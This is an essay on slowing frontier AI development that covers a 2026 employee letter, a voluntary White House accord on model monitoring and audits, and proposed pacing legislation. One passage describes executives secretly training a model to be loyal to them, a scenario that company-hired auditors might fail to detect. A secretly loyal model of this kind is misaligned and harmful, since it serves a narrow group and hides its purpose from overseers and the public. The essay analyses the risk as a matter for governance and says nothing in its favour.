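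### What needed workers can win

Workers can bargain for protection while they are still hard to replace. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days, and they eventually won a contract that bars fully automated cargo equipment until 2030. Everyone who buys imported goods pays for slower ports, and the union will have to bargain again when the contract ends. The union could instead accept the machines in exchange for a lasting share of the income they generate.

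AI researchers have even more leverage for now. When OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. But part of the board's job was to restrain him, so the employees used their leverage to defeat a check on power. Many of them owned shares in the company.

In July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the employees asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately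 pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for a pause.

There were 1,134 signers on the first day, 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By the next day there were more than 1,200, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

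The signers didn't threaten to stop work, and some of their employers supported them, so the letter is poor evidence of what employees could force an unwilling company to do. But it may have helped in the way Kuran describes, by letting people who had worried privately see how many colleagues agreed with them. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. The signers may not have long to act on this knowledge, because automated AI research would make them easier to replace.

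Slower progress would not protect the public by itself, because rulers can buy peace year by year while the public's strength fades. The extra time helps only if people use it to set up a binding arrangement.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially under a plan from the head of the leading company. A slowdown could protect that company's position. One reply is that Amodei's letter asked for government-backed tools that could apply to everyone, which would be fairer than letting each company set its own pace.

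### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The companies joined voluntarily, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and creates neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method.

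The letter had asked for an international way to control the speed of AI development. None of the accord's four commitments limits speed, and only American companies signed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord shares no power by the test that Meng and colleagues use for dictatorships, because a company that broke it would lose only some reputation. Its auditors might also miss the danger that Forethought describes, in which executives secretly train a model to be loyal to them. The auditors are supposed to check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and a secretly loyal model would be doing what the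 executives intended. An auditor hired by those executives would need permission to look for secret loyalty and a way to tell the public about it.

Defenders can point out that companies can start on a voluntary scheme within weeks, while legislation may take years, and the text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. The companies have since accepted dates that outsiders can check. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim for the board committee to meet by then. Missing a date would be embarrassing, but the accord sets no penalty for it.

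### Laws that could slow AI down

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) set out principles for legislation that would go much further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he wants companies to assess risks before they train advanced models or use them internally, and the government to be able to block unsafe ones. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access", which would make it harder for executives to hide what a model was trained to do. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

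A fixed wait between generations of AI has the most effect when progress is fastest. If each generation took 30 days to build the next, a 90-day wait would cut the number of generations from about twelve a year to three. If each took a year, the same wait would cut the number from five to four over five years.

Anthropic has adopted some of this on its own. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees to safety and security work. It also set itself an experimental 14-day wait before using a new model for research on the next one. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #197* in early December that OpenAI was allowing at least some form of embedded evaluators. These steps require the companies to give something up, which makes them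 more believable than a statement, but each company can reverse them at any time.

Some critics think Amodei's proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI could do a great deal of good. If AI can cure diseases, slowing its development means people will die waiting for cures. A country that slowed down alone could also lose some of its ability to defend itself, which is why the letter asked for an international effort. The case for slowing down despite these drawbacks is strongest for short delays, since a few months of lost progress are easier to make up than a lasting loss of control.

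The power to block models can also be abused. A president planning a coup could use it to block rival companies' models while his own systems kept improving. Dividing the decision among an independent agency, the courts and the legislature would make this harder, provided these institutions still had officials who could refuse him and forces that would not simply obey him.
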